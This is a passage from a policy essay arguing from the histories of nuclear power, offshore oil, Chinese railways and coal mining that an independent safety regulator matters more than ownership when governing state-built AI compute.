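The two main parts of Konisky and Teodoro's theory, the difficulty of raising money and the difficulty of punishing a public body, probably apply to AI to different degrees. Towns struggle to pay for clean water because voters dislike higher bills, but a government that has committed tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres can afford to test models and protect their weights. Delay would be the harder safety measure for a public operator, because it is politically damaging when ministers have promised to lead the world in AI.

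Publicly owned AI computing sites would be harder to punish than water utilities. A regulator with thousands of utilities can punish one as a warning to the others without disrupting them. The EU plans at most seven gigafactories, so if public bodies owned them, national leaders and the European Commission would have to decide whether to close one. A fine would mostly move money from one public budget to another. Comparisons between sites would also be weaker with so few of them, although governments could have several operators report the same safety figures to keep some of the benefit that Wallsten and Kosec found.

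There is little direct evidence about facilities owned by national governments. Konisky and Teodoro's data included only 15 federal power plants, 49 federal hospitals and 73 federal water utilities. The federal facilities had more violations under both laws, but the results on enforcement were mixed. None of these facilities was nearly as strategically important as a frontier data centre.

Regulators also have clearer grounds for acting under water law than under AI rules. The EPA sets limits or treatment requirements for more than 90 contaminants, and certified laboratories measure them. Governments have no comparable limit for how much help a model may give to someone designing a pathogen, so an official who wanted to spare a state-owned operator could more easily argue that nothing was wrong. All these studies also count fairly common events, such as late samples or unplanned shutdowns.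 Frontier AI rules chiefly aim to prevent catastrophes, and Hausman notes that nobody can directly measure the risk of one.

A water utility controls the water it sells, but a data centre's owner may not control its customers' models. The evidence on public ownership therefore applies to a site like Paducah only where the government itself has duties, for example if it guards the perimeter. It applies most fully to a state laboratory that owns its machines and trains its own models.

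For a laboratory like that, the enforcement problem matters more than the modest gaps in American violation rates. The government would need a safety regulator independent of the department in charge of the build-out, which the US nuclear weapons plants lacked for decades, and penalties that fall on managers personally, such as a lost promotion. China's government already controls the careers of its state-company managers, so it could make AI safety count in their annual reviews without passing a law.

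## What does the history of nuclear energy show?

In nuclear energy, the independence of the safety regulator seems to have mattered more than who owned the plants. Regulators who also had to promote the industry, or who answered to those who did, played down dangers at private reactors in the United States and Japan and at state-owned ones in the Soviet Union. In France, which has a state-owned operator and an independent regulator, the operator reported cracks in its reactors in 2021 and shut plants down during an energy crisis. But state ownership did help governments hide contamination for decades.

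Five programmes are too few for statistics, but they combine ownership and regulation in usefully different ways.

| Programme | Owner | Who policed safety | What the regulator could see and stop | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American power reactors to 1974 | Mostly private utilities | An agency that also promoted them | Saw designs and test results, and could refuse a licence | Lost public trust, and Congress split the agency |
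| American weapons plants | Federal government, with private contractors running them | The department that owned them | Could see and stop everything, while outsiders saw little | Serious contamination and an FBI raid |
| Soviet power reactors | The state | A committee tied to the ministries that built them | Approved designs that broke its own rules | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| Japanese power reactors to 2012 | Mostly private utilities | An agency inside the industry ministry | Knew of the flood risk but did not order protection | Fukushima, 2011 |
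| French power reactors since 2006 | A state-controlled company | An independent authority | Inspects plants and can shut them | Cracks closed many reactors, without an accident |

### The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting jobs

Nuclear energy in the United States began as a state monopoly. A 1946 law gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) control of almost all nuclear technology and kept the technical data secret. In 1954 Congress opened the industry to private companies, partly because officials feared losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. The AEC then had to build weapons, encourage private reactors and protect the public from the hazards of those reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), an official history from the agency that replaced the AEC, describes these jobs as in many respects incompatible.

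The conflict became public within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, within thirty miles of Detroit. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The commissioners still approved construction, by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the open questions before starting the reactor. Harold Vance, one of the three, said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

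The AEC's chairman had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking, although his staff were still reviewing the application. The agency refused to give the experts' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only in confidence. Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a pro-nuclear think tank, treats the case as an example of how badly promoting nuclear power conflicts with regulating it. In 1966, after Fermi 1 had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and part of its fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

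Congress responded by tying safety reforms to reactor insurance. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, so the industry and the AEC badly wanted the government to insure another $500 million. Senator Clinton Anderson attached the reforms to the 1957 insurance bill, and the AEC accepted them to get the insurance, though it disliked them. From then on, the AEC had to publish the expert panel's reports on licence applications and hold a public hearing on every reactor.

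The AEC's critics had their strongest evidence in the early 1970s. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a main cooling pipe breaks, emergency water has to reach the core quickly. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, AEC researchers heated a nine-inch model core and let its coolant escape through a break. About 90% of the emergency water then ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed a lot from a real reactor, so the result was worrying but inconclusive.

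According to Walker, the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, it was asking President Nixon to support a new breeder programme, and utilities were pressing it for faster licences. It had also moved money to breeder development from safety research, including from a reactor meant to test emergency cooling. The AEC then hurriedly wrote rules on emergency cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, attacked the rules, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. Public hearings on the rules ran for 135 days and produced small but important changes.

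These critics documented concealment and haste, but no accident at a licensed power reactor known to have harmed the public. Walker adds that the AEC's staff often imposed strict standards against the industry's wishes. The staff were also overstretched, as their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970 while their numbers grew by about 50%.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the AEC's work between two new agencies. Critics wanted to end the conflict of interest, while Nixon, facing an oil crisis, had wanted an agency that would license reactors faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The other agency took over research, development and weapons, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

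The split did not immediately produce a good regulator. In 1979 part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission found that the NRC was still too preoccupied with licensing new plants. The NRC then tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Hausman's finding that reactors sold to independent power companies ran somewhat more safely comes from after these changes, so it is little evidence of how safely private owners would run reactors under a weak regulator.

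### The weapons plants that policed themselves

The 1974 Act did not give the NRC authority over the nuclear weapons plants. The Department of Energy and its predecessors owned the plants, set their production targets, wrote their safety rules and judged whether the private contractors who ran them had complied. If a state AI laboratory were placed under the department in charge of the compute build-out, that department would likewise both set the laboratory's targets and regulate its safety.

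The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for bombs from 1952. It had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. After the second fire, independent scientists tested the soil outside the fence and found plutonium, much of it from leaking drums stored in the open. The government had told people living nearby very little about any of this.

For years the department also argued that its duties under atomic energy law exempted the weapons plants from hazardous-waste rules. A federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, which stopped making plutonium parts that year and never restarted. Its contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine, but prosecutors charged no one at the Energy Department. The clean-up took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

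Secrecy lasted longest at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington state. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind found out in 1986, when the Energy Department released about 19,000 pages of documents under public pressure.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small independent body whose staff inspect the weapons sites and can read classified material. The board publishes recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. It can't fine anyone or close a plant. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that limited the board's access to information and staff, and Congress responded the following year by writing a stronger right of access into law.

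The other remedy was the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992. That April, the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, that states could not fine the federal government for past violations of hazardous-waste and water-pollution law. The Act let states and the EPA fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste rules. A fine paid to a state, unlike one paid to the EPA, takes money out of the federal government. Washington state used this kind of power in 2020 to fine the Energy Department about $1 million for withholding data the state needed to oversee the Hanford clean-up.

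Neither remedy gave an outsider full authority over nuclear safety. The Act covers hazardous waste, including waste that is also radioactive, but the department still regulates most radiation and reactor hazards at its own sites. Together, though, the two remedies let outsiders see inside a state-owned weapons complex and gave them some means to penalize it, without the government having to sell any of it.

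### Chernobyl and the forgotten warning

The Soviet state designed, built, owned and regulated its reactors. The best short account of how that worked is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, by advisers to the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency. It revises a 1986 report that had relied on Soviet officials and put most of the blame on the plant's operators. It also reprints the report of a later inquiry that the Soviet regulator ordered.

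The most important fault was in the emergency shutdown system. Operators stop a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, most of the rods carried a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When such a rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water stood under the graphite. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. For the first few seconds, trying to shut down the reactor could therefore speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

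Engineers had seen this happen in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never did. The IAEA's advisers write that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Chernobyl's staff also knew nothing about the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad.

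On 26 April 1986 the operators were running the reactor at low power for a test, with almost all the rods withdrawn. Someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds. According to INSAG-7, nobody knows for certain what started the power surge, but the rods were probably a decisive factor. A second design weakness made the surge worse, because more steam in the core sped up the reaction. The operators had also broken some rules, though several of the violations Soviet officials listed in 1986 turned out not to be violations.

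The regulator had been unable to correct the design. Soviet rules required the designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get the regulator's permission for each one. The safety report for Chernobyl's second pair of reactors listed none, and the authorities approved it anyway in 1975. Until 1984, the nuclear safety committee was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The later inquiry judged that even after 1984 the committee was not independent of the state bodies that built the plants and sold the electricity. Most plants also tied pay to output, which gave staff a reason to keep going when stopping would mean missing a target.

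Soviet experts had identified some of the design faults by early June 1986, but they left these faults out of the account they presented to the IAEA in Vienna that August. The regulator ordered a new inquiry in 1990. The inquiry's chairman, Nikolai Shteynberg, later told Nuclear Engineering International that the head of the agency had agreed to it but warned that it could have serious political consequences.

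State ownership contributed to this failure because it left hardly anyone outside the state able to challenge the RBMK reactor. No Soviet court, insurer or rival company had the information or the standing to do so. In the United States, by contrast, Michigan's governor could demand a report and a newspaper could print a leak.

### Private plants and a captive regulator in Japan

Japan got a similar result with private owners. After the oil crises of the 1970s, its government made nuclear power a national goal, and private utilities built most of the reactors. From 2001 the nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry.

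On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the back-up power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactor cores melted and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented. In the foreword, the commission's chairman blamed a bureaucracy that both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and an industry that had learned to resist regulators and cover up small accidents.

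The regulator had enough information to act. The commission found that since 2006 both the regulator and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Officials knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific orders. In the 1990s regulators had decided that plants did not have to prepare for a long loss of all power, and had asked the utilities to help write the justification. When an inspector reported in 2000 that TEPCO had hidden cracks in its reactors, officials passed the inspector's name to the company. The public learned of the cracks two years later.

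Private ownership did not make the Fukushima accident inevitable. The Onagawa plant belonged to another private utility under the same regulator and was closer to the earthquake, but its builders had put it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. The weak regulator left safety to each company's judgment, and TEPCO's judgment was poor.

In 2012 Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, and the state took control of TEPCO. The regulator has since shown that it can refuse an operator. In 2024 it rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. This was the first such rejection under the new rules.

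### France's cracked pipes

France is the best evidence that state ownership and effective regulation can coexist. The state controls EDF, which runs all the country's power reactors. It held about 84% of the company in 2021 and bought the rest in 2023. The nuclear regulator was part of the government until a 2006 law made it an independent authority, the ASN. Its five commissioners each serve a single six-year term, and ministers cannot remove them for unwelcome decisions.

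In October 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, EDF found signs of damage in the pipes of the safety injection system, which sends emergency water to the core. It told the regulator on 21 October and closed Civaux 2 early to check for the same damage, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022). By 15 December, laboratory analysis had identified the cause as stress corrosion, a kind of cracking EDF had not expected there. EDF then decided to shut two more reactors of the same design at Chooz, a decision that ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system of Civaux* called appropriate.

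The cracks came at a terrible time for the government. AFP's *Safety concerns raised for third French nuclear plant* (2022) reported growing worry about electricity supplies at the height of winter when cracks were found at a third plant. Checks and repairs eventually closed 12 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves EDF's plan for checking corrosion issues*. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* reports that the regulator made EDF do more analysis and that EDF planned to inspect every reactor with new ultrasonic equipment by the end of 2023. French nuclear output fell in 2022 to its lowest level in over thirty years, while Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe. France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980, and EDF lost €17.9 billion.

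In its annual report for 2022, ASN praised EDF as "reactive and responsible", though a regulator's praise for a state company is weak evidence by itself. The episode shows that a state-owned company could report a serious fault promptly and accept huge losses. Because EDF volunteered the first closures, it shows less about whether the regulator could have forced EDF to act.

Earlier cases are better evidence on that question. In October 2016 the ASN ordered EDF to stop five reactors within three months, just before winter, to check for weak steel. In September 2017 it made EDF shut all four reactors at Tricastin until the company had strengthened a canal bank that might have failed in an earthquake. The regulator did make an exception in the summer of 2022, when it let several plants discharge warmer water into rivers than the rules normally allowed. But that exception concerned the environment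 more than reactor safety, and the regulator published it.

### The Energy Department's new power to approve reactors

The United States is now partly reversing its 1974 reform, and AI is one of the reasons. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One directs the Energy Department to approve privately funded reactors on its sites to power AI data centres, with the first meant to be running within 30 months. Another set up a pilot programme in which the department, rather than the NRC, authorises test reactors outside its national laboratories.

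The department would be landlord, promoter and safety regulator on sites like these, much as the AEC was. Its supporters can point out that it has decades of experience with experimental reactors, and that small test reactors contain far less radioactive material than full-sized plants. But the department also has a political deadline. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for the pilot reactors without publishing them, cutting about two-thirds of the pages, and had shared the new version with the companies involved.

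A third order, number 14300, told the NRC to propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months and finish within 18, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Under the order, the NRC must normally decide on a new reactor within 18 months, and should look only at new risks if the Energy or Defense Department has already tested the design. The Energy Department's judgment could therefore carry over into commercial licences. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, the first removal of a sitting commissioner in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society.

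Licensing can be faster without weakening safety. E&E News' *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) existing rules suited large water-cooled reactors but fitted many newer designs poorly. Congress asked for a more efficient NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, before Trump returned to office. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of such efforts in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026) and argue for targeted reforms. They describe a "near-death experience" in the 1990s, when Congress threatened the commission with deep budget cuts unless it changed.

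Hanson's removal is more worrying than most of the new rules because commissioners who expect the president to dismiss them for delaying a project have a reason to approve it, however good the rules are. The French commissioners who closed reactors before winter did not face that risk. The NRC still licenses ordinary commercial plants, so the United States has not gone back to the AEC. But demand for computing has helped weaken the separation between promoter and regulator in nuclear energy, and Congress has not yet created such a separation for AI.

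### Ownership, independence and secrecy

Comparing programmes with the same kind of owner is the clearest way to judge the effect of ownership. The Soviet Union and France both had state-owned reactors, but only France had an independent regulator and a press that could report on it. Japan and the United States both relied mainly on private utilities, but after 1974 only the United States had a regulator outside the department that promoted nuclear power. In both comparisons, the worse accident happened where promoters controlled the regulator.

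Other differences mattered. The RBMK was a more dangerous design than any French reactor, and no French plant has faced a tsunami like the one in 2011. France had partial fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980, and may have been lucky since. A government willing to create an independent regulator may also tolerate bad news in other ways, so the regulator probably does not account for all of France's better record. The Soviet leadership could have passed a French-style law in 1980 and still ignored the regulator's findings.

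Owning its weapons plants also allowed the US government to use its legal immunity to escape fines, which a private utility could not do, and to classify what happened there. The AEC tried to suppress bad news about private reactors too, but the Fermi 1 report reached Congress within weeks and the cooling tests became public within months. People near the Hanford weapons plant waited more than 36 years for such news. With private reactors, the AEC had to hold hearings and deal with companies, states and insurers, so more people could find out what it was hiding.

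Military secrecy explains much of that difference. A state-owned civilian data centre might therefore be no more secretive than EDF, while a state laboratory that built AI for the armed forces would be closer to Hanford.

### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

A regulator who can inspect and close a nuclear reactor site controls most of the risk, because the danger mostly stays at the reactor until something goes wrong. Someone can copy a trained model out of a data centre as a file, so an AI regulator would need authority over the developer and the model as well as the site.

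Nuclear regulators also know much more about what they regulate than AI regulators do. The ASN could ask how deep a crack was and whether a pipe would still hold. Today's AI regulators lack such measurements. They are closer to the AEC of 1956, when the chairman of its expert panel told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". Such judgments are easy to influence, so an independent regulator may matter even more for AI than for a mature nuclear industry.

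Sharing safety information can also be riskier in AI than in nuclear energy. If Ignalina's engineers had published what they learned in 1983, they would have made other plants safer without helping anyone do harm. A detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers as well as defenders, so AI regulators have a better reason for secrecy than nuclear regulators did.

AI also develops much faster than nuclear power. Congress took twenty years to separate the regulation of civilian nuclear power from its promotion, but reactors took so long to build that many of those affected by the change had not yet started up. EDF planned to spend more than a year inspecting its fleet, and in that time an AI developer may replace its best model several times. A government that builds compute first and plans to create an independent regulator later could therefore miss several generations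 of models.

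## What do oil, railways and coal mining show?

Oil and railways mostly support the lesson from nuclear energy that a regulator's independence matters more than who owns the facilities. Norway has regulated a state oil company fairly well for decades. An American agency that also collected oil revenue failed to police private drillers before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and a Chinese ministry that regulated its own railways put faulty signals into service. Chinese coal mining is the best case for state-led concentration. The government closed tens of thousands of small mines, and deaths per tonne fell by about 99% in twenty years. The closures explain much of that fall, but the mines that stayed open also became far safer. It is hard to show that state ownership was the reason.

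### Norway's state oil company and its regulator

In 1972 Norway's parliament set up a state oil company, Statoil (now called Equinor), and a separate Norwegian Petroleum Directorate. Statoil would look for oil and sell it, a ministry would set policy, and the directorate would provide technical expertise and oversee every operator, including Statoil. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* credits this division of roles with reducing conflicts of interest and leaving Statoil free to concentrate on business.

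In practice the separation was incomplete. The directorate also managed the country's oil resources, so it had an interest in production as well as safety until 2004, when the government moved responsibility for safety to a new Petroleum Safety Authority. For much of that time, though, the directorate answered to the labour ministry on safety and to the oil ministry on everything else.

Norway's worst offshore accident happened under this system. In March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized after a cracked brace gave way, and 123 people died. Private companies owned and used the platform, and several agencies shared responsibility for its safety. Norway then gave the directorate the leading role and made operators show that they were controlling their own risks. Since the mid-1980s, no accident on a Norwegian platform or rig has killed more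 than a few people, although two helicopter crashes have killed 12 and 13 people.

After each of two near-disasters at Statoil, the regulator investigated the state-controlled company and published harsh findings. In 2004 gas from a well escaped under Statoil's Snorre A platform, and the company paid a fine of 80 million kroner (about $12 million). In 2010 it lost control of a well at Gullfaks C, and the regulator concluded that only chance had prevented a major accident.

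*Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), by the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, explains that the Norwegian regulator does not approve a company's safety plans before drilling, but can read them at any time and checks them during audits. The regulator believes formal approval would suggest the government had taken over responsibility for safety, and would tie up its staff in paperwork. California's SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks that no official has to approve. But California has no inspectors who routinely check whether the developers follow them.

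Norway's politicians have also restrained Statoil. PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford University, describes the country's oil governance as "messy and political" but able to curb the company's excesses at a few important moments. In the mid-1980s, for example, parliament moved a large part of Statoil's oil income directly to the state because many members thought the company was becoming too powerful.

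### Ten countries and the Norwegian model

Other oil producers have tried to copy Norway, with mixed results. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, compared ten countries that ran their oil sectors in very different ways. They concluded that a country could develop its oil successfully without separating the oil company, the policymakers and the regulator. Separation worked where officials were highly capable and politicians faced strong competition. Leaders without serious rivals often managed well with one body that filled all three roles, although that arrangement might not survive a change in politics.

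However, Thurber and colleagues thought a country with weak institutions and few capable officials might do better to keep all three functions together until it had more such officials. The hardest cases combined lively political competition with weak institutions. *The Limits of Institutional Design*, a related study of eight countries, gives Nigeria as an example. Nobody there could control the whole sector, but a separate regulator was often impossible to establish.

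Both studies measured how well countries developed their oil, not how safely they did it. A single body could pump oil efficiently while ignoring dangers and hiding them from the public. The Natural Resource Governance Institute (NRGI), which studies how governments manage oil and minerals, rated Saudi Aramco high on meeting its government's technical and economic goals but Saudi Arabia weak on public accountability. Mexico and its state company Pemex had roughly the opposite ratings. A Gulf government might therefore build data centres quickly through one powerful agency without making AI any safer.

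The point about scarce expertise applies to AI even in rich countries, because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model. If a government spread them across several agencies, each might have too few to do the job. It could instead put them all in one body that does not answer to the department building the data centres.

### Deepwater Horizon and the agency that sold the leases

On 20 April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Eleven people died and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official inquiry's report, attributes the blowout to a series of company decisions that saved time and money but whose risks no one fully appreciated. Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, had prepared cement that repeatedly failed the company's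 own laboratory tests. In a survey of Transocean crews a few weeks before the accident, 46% felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was responsible for policing these companies, but it also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue. Interior secretary James Watt had created it in 1982 while trying to expand offshore drilling. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the leases became the federal treasury's second-largest source of income. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the inquiry's finding that "MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The inquiry also found that the agency lacked money, expertise and adequate rules. For example, MMS did not require the pressure test that the crew misread on the night of the blowout, and had never explained how to run it.

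Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* points to politics as well as the agency's structure. In the years before the spill, American political preferences had gradually shifted from drilling safety towards oil and gas production. If that shift was the main cause, a separate safety agency would have faced much the same pressure as MMS did.

Events after the spill give this explanation some support. The Interior Department moved revenue collection to its own office in 2010, and in 2011 it split leasing and safety between two new bureaus. The Chemical Safety Board reports that by October 2011 members of Congress were already criticising the safety regulator's director for not doing enough to speed up permits. In 2012 they complained that rigs were leaving for Brazil. The reform was also shallow, since both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary, and the head of the safety bureau was as far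 below the interior secretary as the head of MMS had been.

The accident record since then is too short to show whether the split worked. The United States has had two enormous offshore blowouts, near Santa Barbara in 1969 and in the Gulf in 2010, and none in the 15 years since the split. If such blowouts happen once every 40 years on average and the split did nothing to change that, the chance of 15 years without one would still be e^(−15/40), or about 69%.

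Under the new system, the safety bureau required oil companies to have outside auditors check their safety management, but it let an industry-sponsored organisation accredit those auditors. In 2014 the bureau complained that some of the reports it received were "nothing more than a completed checklist". The Chemical Safety Board warned that the system could turn into ineffective self-regulation unless officials judged the audits for themselves. The external audits that AI companies promised in the White House accord could become ineffective in the same way.

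On 10 July 2026 the government reversed part of the reform by combining leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management, and that reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to the companies. Revenue collection stays separate, so the new agency does not fully recreate MMS. But the department leaves out an important finding from the official inquiry, which also concluded that the industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight.

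Donald Boesch, a marine scientist who served on the inquiry, called the merger "worrisome" because it could bring back the old conflict of interest, according to a New York Times report excerpted in beSpacific's *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining* (2026). *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports similar warnings from people who had investigated the regulators after the spill. Seven weeks after the merger, the agency's acting director was preparing to leave for a job at Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

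### China's Ministry of Railways

China's Ministry of Railways built the country's high-speed lines, ran the trains on them and enforced the safety rules. On 23 July 2011 lightning struck near the city of Wenzhou, and a train stalled on the track. The signalling system failed to stop the train behind, and the collision killed 40 people and injured 172. Workers broke up and buried some of the wreckage within a day, which convinced many people that the ministry was hiding evidence.

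The State Council, China's cabinet, blamed the ministry as well as the lightning. According to Xin's *Wenzhou crash 'due to design failures'* (2011), its investigators found "serious design flaws" in the control equipment at a nearby station and held 54 people responsible. They also found that officials had made mistakes in buying and managing the equipment. *China blames design flaws for rail crash* (The Financial Express, 2011) reported that the State Council said the ministry had handled the rescue badly and released information too slowly.

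A government investigating its own ministry could therefore reach damaging conclusions, at least after widespread public anger. But the investigators missed their legal deadline of 20 November with little explanation, and Chinese state media criticised the delay, according to *54 officials blamed for train crash*, a news report circulated by the academic mailing list MCLC. The findings appeared on 28 December, and the trade magazine Railway Gazette noted that they lacked some technical details. The best-known person the investigators blamed was Liu Zhijun, a former railway minister who had already lost the post over corruption charges, so blaming Liu did little damage to the government. The Deepwater Horizon inquiry took longer, almost nine months, but it held public hearings and published its evidence in much more detail.

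The Chinese government acted quickly once its leaders wanted safer trains. On 10 August, 18 days after the crash, the State Council decided to lower train speeds, and the top speed on the fastest lines fell from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour. The ministry also stopped building new lines, recalled the faulty equipment and planned to cut investment by 15% in 2012, according to China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011).

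The American government found it harder to stop private companies. In May 2010 the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, but a federal judge blocked the order in June after a company that carried supplies to the rigs sued. The department issued a new order in July and lifted it in October. A Chinese-style build-out would probably make it easier to pause AI training everywhere at once, if national leaders wanted to.

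Debt also contributed to the railway slowdown, alongside safety concerns. By June 2011 the ministry owed 2.1 trillion yuan, nearly 50% more than at the end of 2009, and was struggling to pay for new lines. When economic growth weakened in 2012, the government raised the year's rail investment target several times. The fastest trains did not return to 350 kilometres an hour until 2017, so the lower speed limits lasted much longer than the investment cuts.

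In March 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry. A new state company, China Railway Corporation, took over its trains and debts, and a new National Railway Administration took over safety regulation. The last railway minister became head of the company and kept ministerial rank, while the head of the regulator was a vice-minister. A regulator can struggle to discipline people who outrank its own staff, as Eaton and Kostka found with state power companies in Shanxi.

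The high-speed network has since grown to about 48,000 kilometres, roughly five or more times its 2011 length, and no crash on it has killed nearly as many passengers. The new regulator may have helped, but the ministry had replaced or modified the faulty controls before the regulator existed. Abolishing the ministry does at least show that a government can separate safety regulation from operations without privatising anything.

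### Closing China's small coal mines

Konisky and Teodoro found that publicly owned American facilities broke slightly more rules than private ones. Chinese coal mines seem to show the reverse. In the early 2000s, the large mines controlled by the central and provincial governments had roughly one death per million tonnes of coal, while small township and village mines had about five to twelve, depending on the year.

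The small mines often lacked proper ventilation or equipment for draining explosive gas. Many had short leases, which gave their operators little reason to invest, and local officials sometimes protected them because they brought in taxes, jobs or bribes. Over the following two decades, the government closed most of them or merged them into larger mines. China had more than 80,000 coal mines in the mid-1990s and now has fewer than 5,000. In Shanxi province, officials made private owners sell to larger companies, mostly state-owned, and cut the number of mines from about 2,600 to just over 1,000 within three years. Some owners complained that they were paid too little.

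Deaths in China's coal mines fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to 245 in 2022, according to Hou, a reporter for the news site Jiemian, while output more than tripled.

| | Deaths | Output (million tonnes) | Deaths per million tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual figures for 2002 | 7,000 | 1,400 | 5 |
| If large state mines had produced all the coal in 2002 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1 |
| Actual figures for 2022 | 245 | 4,500 | 0.05 |

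Closing small mines cannot fully explain the fall in the death rate. Moving all production to mines like the large state ones would have cut the rate by about four-fifths, but in 2002 the average death rate at large state mines was about twenty times the rate at mines in 2022.

### Ownership, technology or altered reporting?

Underreporting is the most obvious alternative explanation, since mine owners and officials both have reasons to hide deaths. A 2004 programme gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths and held back officials' promotions if deaths exceeded them. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found far fewer reported death totals just above the ceilings than just below them, which suggests that officials manipulated the numbers.

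However, false reports could not explain a fall this large. If mines had concealed half of all deaths in 2022 and none in 2002, the death rate would still have fallen by about 98%. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights group, reports in *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* (2021) that the official total of 225 deaths in 2020 roughly matched its own records. Those records relied heavily on news reports, so they would have missed a well-hidden accident. Wright concludes in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021) that the figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement.

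Machinery explains part of the fall in deaths per tonne. A mine that replaces half its workers with machines will usually have fewer deaths for the same output, even if each remaining worker faces the same danger. In 2010 China had about fifteen times as many deaths per million tonnes as the United States, but only 1.15 times as many per hour worked, because its mines needed about fourteen times as much labour for each tonne. The hourly gap was unusually small that year because an explosion in West Virginia raised American deaths. In a more typical year, the Chinese hourly rate would have been two or three times the American one. But it had been six times as high in 2002, so an hour's work in a Chinese mine had become safer too.

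Size and ownership are harder to separate. In the early 2000s, the state owned nearly all the large mines, and village or township governments owned many of the small ones, at least on paper. The comparison is therefore mainly between large and small mines, with public ownership in both groups. American coal mines are run by private companies and have lower death rates than China's, which suggests that large, well-equipped mines under a strong regulator can be safe without state ownership.

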